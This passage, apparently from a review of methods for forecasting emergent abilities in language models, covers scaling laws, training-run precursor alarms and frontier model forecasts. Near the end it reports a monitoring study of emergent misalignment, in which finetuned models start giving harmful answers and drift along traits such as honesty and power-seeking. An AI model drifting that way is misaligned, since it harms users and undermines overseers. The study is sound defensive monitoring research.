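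*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. However, the average can be low even when the error is large on the few tasks that jump, and past scores contain little information while they stay at chance.

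*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) addresses jumps more directly by focusing on reasoning benchmarks where abilities seem to emerge. It changes how the small model's loss on solutions is calculated so that the loss better matches the target task. The method beat small models 7 to 13 times larger that lacked this change. But researchers have tested few such methods on very hard tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier work on scaling laws for benchmarks had not covered graduate-level science or olympiad programming. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the overall record as mixed, because laws for task scores carry over errors from the laws they build on and add their own.

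### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred attempts will all fail 99% of the time. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues therefore kept sampling answers to each question until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. Their method, called PassUntil, estimates the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts.

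They then derived a law for how the success rate should grow. As with exact-match scoring, the probabilities of the answer's tokens multiply. If the loss on each of these tokens falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then

success rate ≈ exp(−c/N^a)

where c and a are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose that a is 0.3, so that a tenfold increase in size halves the exponent. Halving the exponent has the same effect as taking the square root of the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would then be the start of this invented series:

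| Relative size | Success rate | Expected score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 100 | 6% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 49% | 49 |

The ordinary scores show nothing for the two smallest models, but those models' measured success rates are enough to calculate the rest of the table.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the first series, and the actual rate was 5.990%. They report making this prediction before training the larger model, which is rare in this literature.

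That prediction was also the most accurate of the four compared. The same method was 3% too high on HumanEval for the second series and 19% too high on a task of guessing films from emojis. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and about 2.6 times the compute. The largest model's success rate on the emoji task was still only 0.26%, so the experiment didn't test whether the law holds through a jump.

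The forecaster has to name the task in advance and needs an automatic way to check answers. Multiple-choice questions don't work, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. For questions that small models never answer correctly, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer. They used easier questions to work out how the two are related.

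### Finetuning small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that finetuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. They used this shift to estimate how strong a model must be to show the ability without finetuning.

They began by describing a jump with two straight lines. A model's score stays at a floor until its pretraining loss falls to some value E, and then rises steadily as the loss falls further. The forecaster finetunes many saved copies of a small model, each on a different number of examples D, and finds how E depends on D. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula

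E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the predicted threshold without finetuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the formula on the OpenLLaMA family of models, using four benchmarks: MMLU, the word problems in GSM8K, a test of common sense, and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formula only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, then compared the predicted thresholds with the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which already existed. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

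A margin of 0.1 is fairly wide. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a difference in loss of about that size between a 3-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Snell and colleagues report that many of the errors were much smaller, but they used this margin to decide how far ahead the method works. By that standard, the method could predict the MMLU threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K and about 2 for the other two benchmarks.

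Snell and colleagues also predicted when larger LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The largest existing LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed.

The method predicts when an ability will appear, but it was not designed to predict how strong the ability will become. It requires a specific task and usually at least a few hundred training examples. To predict a dangerous ability, the developer would have to train small models to do the dangerous task.

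Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later. They expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the multi-step tasks agents perform.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

An average score can stay flat because models improve on some questions while getting worse on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models and found this pattern on six multiple-choice tasks. They sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. As training compute increased, scores on easy questions rose, dipped, and then rose, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the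 easy questions began their second rise, and then the average went up sharply.

One hard question in MMLU asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave it an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". If a model learns some physics before it learns to handle the negation, the probability it gives the correct answer will fall before it rises.

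Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the threshold of the jump. They then extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, while an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not.

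This test was easier than a real forecast. Wu and Lo found each threshold by looking at a graph that included the stronger models, and a forecaster in the past would not have known where to stop fitting. They also chose curve shapes to match the patterns they had already seen. The curve for easy questions was a fifth-degree polynomial, a flexible formula that can rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data. Sorting the questions by difficulty may also exaggerate the pattern. The hard group contains some questions that small models got wrong partly by bad luck, and stronger models will tend to do better on those anyway.

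The method must be applied to a specific task, and so far it works only for multiple-choice tasks. Wu and Lo acknowledge that some tasks with a jump may not show these opposing trends.

### Abilities shared across public models

A single model family, such as GPT-3, often has too few sizes to show what happens during a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled such gaps with 77 public models from 21 families. But some families perform better than others with the same compute, so compute is a poor scale for comparing models across families.

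Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a scale based on test scores. They collected each model's results on eight standard benchmarks and looked for weighted averages that captured most of the differences between models. One average, a kind of general-ability score, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each model family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from a model's three ability scores to its score on the target task.

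Four of the targets were tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the non-arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the weaker models could already do the tasks. They often predicted the rise accurately from models that did only slightly better than chance, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute.

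The same approach used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks. In both cases the stronger models already existed, but Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By September they had 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the curves for the emergent tasks still predicted the scores well.

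This is the best test of the four methods, because nobody could adjust the curves to fit the new models. However, the curves take a model's benchmark scores as input, and Ruan and colleagues could measure those only after the models came out. The test shows that someone who knows a new model's general abilities can predict its score on a particular task. To forecast that score before training the model, a developer would also have to predict its general abilities from its training compute and earlier models in its family, which adds another source of error.

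### What kind of emergence do these methods overcome?

The four methods all reduce theory-relative emergence. Each starts with a theory and information that do not yield the jump, and adds something that does:

| Method | What the forecaster had | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until success (Hu and colleagues) | Scores of zero from small models | Their actual success rates, and a law for how the rates grow |
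| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | Scores at chance from prompted models | A relation between the threshold and the number of training examples |
| Splitting by difficulty (Wu and Lo) | A flat average | Separate trends for easy and hard questions |
| Shared abilities (Ruan and colleagues) | Compute, and a few models from one family | Ability scores that are comparable across families, and a curve from them to the task |

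In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, most of these additions supply a bridge law, and sampling and splitting also add to the attributes the forecaster knows. None of the methods addresses collective emergence. The abilities still come from many interacting parameters, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how they interact.

In every case the forecaster has to choose the target task in advance. Ruan and colleagues can calculate general ability scores without a target task, but they still need some models' scores on that task to fit the last curve.

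### When small models show no trace

Hu and colleagues found tasks on which their law failed. They tested eight tasks that ask a model to follow unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates grew increasingly faster than the law predicted. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. They could fit a curve to the faster growth afterwards, but they don't claim they can predict it.

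They proved that the need for several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the law. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest step holds back the rest, so growth slows relative to the law. They propose instead that a network contains more than one mechanism for the same task. If the better mechanism determines the success rate, growth accelerates when a fast-improving mechanism overtakes a slow one. Their only evidence is that the resulting curve fits the data better.

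An invented example shows why such a change is hard to foresee. Both mechanisms follow the law, but with different constants:

| Relative size | Old mechanism | New mechanism | Success rate that a tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | practically zero | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.3% | about 1 in 500 million | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 45% | 45% |

If a forecaster fits the law to the two smallest models, it will correctly predict a 2% success rate for the third. It will also predict 6% for the largest model, which will actually succeed 45% of the time. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the new mechanism almost never produces a correct answer at the two smallest sizes, and its rare successes would look like the old mechanism's.

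If there is no old mechanism, the small models' measured success rate is zero. Even 100,000 failed attempts put an upper limit only on those models' success rates, not on a larger model's. Finetuning may not help either, because if a small model can't learn the task even from many examples, there is no shifted threshold to measure. The curves that Ruan and colleagues fit also need at least some models above chance. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls emergent behaviour an important conceptual challenge for experiments that use small models in place of large ones.

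A forecaster can sometimes find signs of a coming jump by testing more small models or by testing them on simpler tasks. For example, someone with only one of the smaller Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied could have missed the ability to repeat a string. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that uses simpler tasks to predict performance on harder ones. For three-digit addition, a tester could check whether small models can add a single column and carry a digit.

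This approach depends on knowing which simpler skills matter. A model might have all of them and still lack whatever combines them, like the addition program with no loop to move it to the next column. Tests of the simpler skills would then show that the ability is possible, but not at what size a model will acquire it.

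## Can a jump be forecast during a training run?

During training, a developer can measure quantities inside the network, and researchers have found several that change before a jump. To work as a warning, such a quantity must change early enough for someone to act, and must not change in the same way when no jump is coming.

### What counts as a forecast

Many warning signs look good in hindsight, so Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes a standard for testing them. A forecast that meets it has five parts:

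- an event, stated in advance as a fixed level of performance;
- an alarm that uses only the measurements available at that moment, with one alarm per run;
- a lead time, counted in training steps from the alarm to the event;
- an interval in which the event should fall, with a record of how often it does;
- a false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs that set off the alarm among those in which the ability never forms.

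Without runs in which the ability never forms, a rule that predicted a jump at the first step of every run would look excellent, since it would miss no jumps and give the longest possible warning. A run stopped early is a poor substitute, because the ability may have formed later. Howe therefore also trained "blocked" networks, in which the data or the architecture prevents the ability from forming.

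Researchers often report how well the order of the alarms matches the order of the jumps across training runs, usually as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same. A rule can score well on this measure even if it only detects the jump as it happens. Suppose three runs jump at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000. One rule sounds the alarm at steps 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000, and another at steps 5,990, 6,490 and 6,990. Both have a correlation of 1, but the first gives 1,000 steps of warning and the second gives 10. A rule that always sounded the alarm just after the jump would also have a correlation of 1.

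### Thirty networks that differ only by seed

Howe applied the standard to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on a previous-token head and an induction head. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token affects the probabilities of the next one and earlier passages recur at varying distances. If the distance were fixed, a network could copy by counting positions, without an induction head. The event was the point at which repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 on two tests in a row. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

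The networks reached that point after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm went off when a score for how much attention a first-layer head gives to the previous token reached 0.10. The rank correlation between alarm times and event times was 0.977, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, about 15% of the training up to the event.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the best threshold in hindsight. The loss alarm ranked the runs just as well, with a correlation that was also 0.977, but it gave almost no warning. Its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the event.

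To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe looked at how the lead varied in 15 of the runs and chose an interval meant to contain 90% of events, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This interval is 300 steps wide. Without measuring the head, a forecast based only on when earlier runs had acquired induction would have needed an interval of about 1,750 steps. Howe then recorded the rule publicly and tested it unchanged on new runs with different settings.

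| Test | Events inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, the other 15 seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The new language was not very different from the original, because Howe generated both with the same program and changed only which tokens tend to follow which. Each test also had only ten runs. Still, the rule could easily have failed on fresh runs.

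### Where the rule broke down

The blocked runs in the first experiment were an easy test for the alarm. Ten of them used the same language without repetition, and the previous-token head never formed in those runs. Only the current token helps predict the next one in that language, so a head that looks at the previous token would not improve the network's predictions. Howe had expected the head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms.

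Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one, so the head is useful even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. A stricter rule, which Howe had specified before running the test, required both that the head had formed and that the network had begun to copy a little. It gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs in either language. In ten trap-language runs that did acquire induction, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

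The assumption of a fixed delay between alarm and event also failed. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) made it 2.35 times as long. A delay of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, so the event would come over 1,000 steps after the forecast interval ended. The rule had passed its earlier tests because the settings changed in those tests happened not to affect how long induction took to appear.

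Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event (median 84%, range 74% to 90%). The revised rule puts the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it was right in all five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. This rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, a width of 1,250 steps. For the original 30 networks, that is only modestly better than a prediction based on when earlier runs with the same settings acquired induction. The revised rule is more useful when the settings are new.

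Howe studied 466 runs of grokking, where networks generalise long after memorising their training examples, and fitted alarms for two tasks, modular arithmetic and recognising handwritten digits. Neither task's thresholds worked on the other. For digits, the rule that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs with new random seeds. That rule relied partly on the total size of the network's weights, and the median warning fell to zero in runs where an intervention controlled that size. For modular arithmetic, no rule kept false alarms below 5%. Some networks that were blocked from making the jump had already built the internal structure for the task, so they looked closer to a jump than networks that were about to make one.

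Some evidence from ordinary language models suggests that the precursor comes first. In public Pythia models, Howe found the previous-token head after 1.07 billion tokens of training, when copying was still almost absent. Howe found both copying and induction heads in the next saved version, at about 2.1 billion. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying appeared by 21 billion. The saved versions are much too far apart to measure a lead time, even for the Pythia sizes that have ten seeds.

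The work is a preprint by a single author, who trained the networks on one consumer graphics card and tested language models on only one ability. The author recorded the rules in advance in their own public repository, not with a third party. As of early October 2026, no independent replication seems to have appeared, so the exact figures are provisional.

### Forecasting the time from the settings

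Much of the variation in when induction appears comes from settings that a developer chooses before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text. They varied the batch size B, here the number of passages in each training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

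574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the length of the passages reduces it to about 1,800, because the network sees more text at each step. The total amount of text still rises by about 30%, since each step now contains twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference, which fits Olsson and colleagues' results.

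A developer can make this forecast before training starts, which gives it the longest lead of any method here. The formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times, including those of public models with up to 7 billion parameters. But that figure measures how well the formula fits the data, and a correlation over such a wide range of settings can be high even if individual predictions have sizeable errors. Aoyama and colleagues did refit the formula with three different seeds for six combinations of settings, and it fitted well each time.

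The formula has no term for the learning rate, which affected the timing in Howe's experiments, and it predicts the same timing for every seed. The differences in timing among Howe's 30 networks are therefore emergent relative to a theory that uses only the settings. A forecaster who also knows when the previous-token head formed can largely derive them.

Aoyama and colleagues also examined whether induction heads form at all. They generated artificial text and varied two properties. One was how often a token reappears within a passage, as a share of all tokens. The other was how reliably the same token follows it again. Their fitted boundary is

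reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If a tenth of tokens are repeats, the token that followed the earlier occurrence has to follow again about 37% of the time for heads to form. If only one in a hundred tokens is a repeat, this reliability has to be about 89%. Counting repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether heads will form, because they formed when the frequency of repeats was 0.1 and the reliability 0.3, but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. A developer could measure both frequency and reliability in a dataset before training on it.

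### Early signs of grokking

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the first 400 steps of training whether a network would later generalise. One of their networks memorised its modular sums within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise. They noticed that training loss tends to oscillate early on in networks that later generalise, and measured the strength of these oscillations with a Fourier transform, which separates a curve into waves of different frequencies. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the pattern of early oscillation strength resembled the pattern of accuracy after 10,000 steps.

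The oscillations can be used to forecast whether grokking will happen, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues support this with the resemblance between the maps, which is weaker evidence than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. They also note that high learning rates increase oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking, which could cause false alarms. Because the comparison is between different settings, it is unclear how much the oscillations improve on a forecast made from the settings alone.

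Other signals appear closer to the jump. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers, divided by the spread among examples that share an answer. In eight runs on modular multiplication, this ratio crossed its alarm threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before the network generalised. All eight runs generalised, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. On a harder task, combining reorderings of five objects, the alarm came at step 5,400 and the jump at step 20,200. An alarm is therefore little help in predicting when the jump will come until someone has measured the usual delay for that task.

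Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tests whether the order of training examples matters. Starting from the same parameters, Xu trains for one step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the results. The difference rose before the jump in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 on a task about turning commands into actions. For the second task, Xu fitted a formula for the lead, the number of steps between the rise and the jump, as 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. For a run that groks at step 1,700, this gives a plausible lead of about 970 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked at about step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training.

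Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported lead times and false alarms together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, two months before Howe wrote that earlier work had never scored such signals as forecasts. Their method tracks the probabilities that a network gives to correct answers, fits a simple linear model to how these change over a short period, and raises an alarm when the fit becomes poor. They tested it on modular addition, with five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't.

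| Alarm threshold | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that did not | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Medium, in two periods in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| High | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Wang and colleagues chose the medium threshold in advance, and only four of its ten alarms were right. On another group of seeds, the same threshold produced no alarms. Yet the signal ranks runs well, scoring a run that grokked above one that didn't about 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues present the signal as a way to find periods worth inspecting, and explicitly not as a universal early warning.

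### Signals that need no known mechanism

A forecaster can use the previous-token head as a precursor only if they know that induction depends on it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks a more general quantity, the local learning coefficient. It measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set to keep the loss near its current low value.

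Suppose a network has one parameter, w, with a best value of zero. If the loss is w^2, the values of w that keep it below a small amount e cover a length of 2e^(1/2). If the loss is w^4, they cover 2e^(1/4). When e is 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second network tolerates much larger errors in w. The local learning coefficient is the exponent of e, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With many parameters, the volume of low-loss settings replaces the length, and the formula can include an extra logarithmic factor. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by moving the parameters randomly near their current values and averaging how much the loss rises.

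They trained a small two-layer language model and used plateaus in the coefficient to divide its training into stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. It learned longer common sequences by step 6,500, then formed previous-token heads by step 8,500 and induction heads by step 17,000. They found no notable change in a fifth stage.

This method detects stages only after they have happened. A plateau can't be recognised until the curve starts to move again, and Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before looking for plateaus. Researchers can use the coefficient to detect that something has changed in a network nobody understands, but not to predict which ability will appear.

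Their detailed measurements are more promising for forecasting. The heads that later produced induction began to exchange information during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it. This exchange could become an earlier precursor, but Hoogland and colleagues used later parts of the run to know which heads to examine. Some first-layer heads also paid more attention to the previous token during the second stage, while the model was learning common sequences. Real text therefore seems to resemble Howe's trap language, in which such heads are useful without induction.

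Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer's *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes warning signs based on the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. According to Howe, these signs appear before abrupt changes in four settings, but the paper reports no lead times or false-alarm rates, so their accuracy as forecasts is still unknown.

Howe's own attempt at a general spectral signal shows why scoring matters. At first the signal gave a median lead of 34,200 steps on grokking. In a second test it gave false alarms in new blocked runs, and it was responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training procedure. A long lead in the first set of runs is therefore not enough to trust a signal, though this result doesn't show that Hennick and Corlouer's signals would fail.

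### What it would take to use this on a large model

The forecasts of when induction appears succeeded because researchers already knew which ability they were looking for, how to test for it and which heads produce it. Developers rarely know this about the abilities that worry them. Kendiukhov describes the search for such mechanisms as labour-intensive. Newer methods automate part of it by finding the smallest set of weights that computes a particular intermediate result, but a researcher still has to guess which result to look for. Researchers also usually work out a mechanism by studying a network that already has the ability. Before the first model acquires an ability, they have no such network to study, unless a smaller model can learn the same ability through special training.

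To forecast three-digit addition, a developer would first have to find the parts of a smaller model that add columns and carry digits, and learn which of them form early. The developer would then train models that are blocked from learning addition, perhaps by using text without any sums. Some of these models should be trained on text that could produce the early parts anyway. For instance, a head that lines up digits might also help a model copy telephone numbers, and would then form whether or not the model was going to learn addition.

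Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for the correctly designed alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%. To show that it is below 5%, a developer would need about 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. Even at a 5% rate, monitoring 100 abilities would produce about five false alarms in a run where none of the abilities formed. Blocked runs at full scale would be far too expensive, so the developer would have to calibrate the alarm on small models, and transferring fitted thresholds failed in Howe's experiments.

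The warning might also be short. If the 84% figure held for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run, the warning would come around day 51. Nine days could be enough to pause training or prepare stricter tests, if the developer was measuring the right component every day.

Monitoring has already detected a different kind of change in somewhat larger models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After further training on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, these models can start giving harmful answers on many subjects. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of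 the dangerous saved copies of the model and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

That is much better than the grokking alarms, but it mainly measures detection. The monitor went off at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, a count that includes alarms that gave no advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using it as a lightweight check to help developers decide when to run more demanding behavioural tests. They calibrated it on runs whose behaviour they had already measured, and they warn that it may need recalibrating if the architecture or training method changes.

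## How well have forecasts of frontier models done?

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Their developers could test many of the forecasting methods described so far, but rarely publish the results. OpenAI published results for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3, both from forecasts based on training compute. Compute has since become a weaker predictor, and most public forecasts now extrapolate a trend over time.

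### Forecasts from compute for GPT-4 and Llama 3

In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers explain how they predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. They fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is a negative constant, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate.

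The GPT-4 Technical Report predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from the HumanEval programming test, based on models with up to 1,000 times less compute. It found that the average of −ln(success rate) over the problems falls as a power of compute. Hu and colleagues later derived a law of the same form for model size.

Researchers can fit this law only to problems that the small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI's researchers therefore left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, where a jump from zero was most likely, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. They show the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. They report that the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

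OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, but published them only with the results. It also kept the model's size, data and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

The report also describes a task that went against the trend, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10. It loses $89 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the bettor won. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in the solved examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. A model can therefore get all the examples right by looking only at the outcome, and then fail when a bad bet wins.

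Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. Wu and Lo later found the same fall and rise on hard multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 differed from the earlier models in more than size, so the reversal alone doesn't show what caused it.

Forecasters outside OpenAI had less information. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews an attempt to predict GPT-4's abilities from scaling laws and public knowledge of GPT-3. Its author thinks the biggest limitation was ignoring algorithmic advances, such as the model's ability to take images as input.

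*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of the accuracy of a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers made the forecast with the two-step method, using small models trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. The large model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. The forecast slightly underestimated the large model's accuracy.

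The paper shows this result for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, on which Bhagia and colleagues' later forecasts were off by more than ten percentage points. In the second step, from loss to accuracy, Meta's researchers had the advantage of being able to add the Llama 2 models to the curve, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The post-trained version of the new model also scored 96.9%. If the accuracy they were predicting was similarly close to the maximum, it lay on the flat upper part of the curve, where an error in the predicted loss has little effect on the predicted accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can work over a large range of compute, but weak evidence that it can predict a jump.

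The same paper also shows that effects measured in small models can disappear in large ones. When Meta's researchers added mathematics problems to the last part of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on the GSM8K word problems improved by 24%, but the improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

### Why pretraining compute became a weaker guide

OpenAI's earlier models each used roughly 100 times more compute than the previous generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks, including coding.

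Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes this to post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute productively in post-training, by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its rough example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training produces a model as good as one that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

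A trend fitted to pretraining compute can remain accurate for models that differ mainly in pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits such a trend to eight Llama 3 models and extends it to GPT-4.5. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. It performed at least as well as the trend predicted. The same trend would be misleading for GPT-5, because so much of that model's improvement came from a training stage that the trend doesn't measure.

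Epoch AI adds that "training compute" has become hard to define. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The figure for the final training run also leaves out compute used in the experiments that made it possible. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

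Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but neither OpenAI nor independent analysts appear to have published a compute figure that would confirm or refute this. Such figures also seem to be missing for the other leading models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders therefore can't test whether a law based on compute still holds for these models.

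A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer each question. Users can often choose this setting, so one model can have several scores. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026, gives an example from a composite index by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting but was level with its rivals at a lower one. A forecast of a model's score therefore needs to state the setting as well as the task and the prompt.

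### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

If post-training now accounts for much of the improvement, a forecaster needs a law for that stage too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one for reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and fitted its success rate R with

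R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is now the compute used for reinforcement learning. R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B controls how steep the rise is. With B = 2, close to the value they found for their preferred training method, the model has made 20% of the gain at half of M and 80% at twice M.

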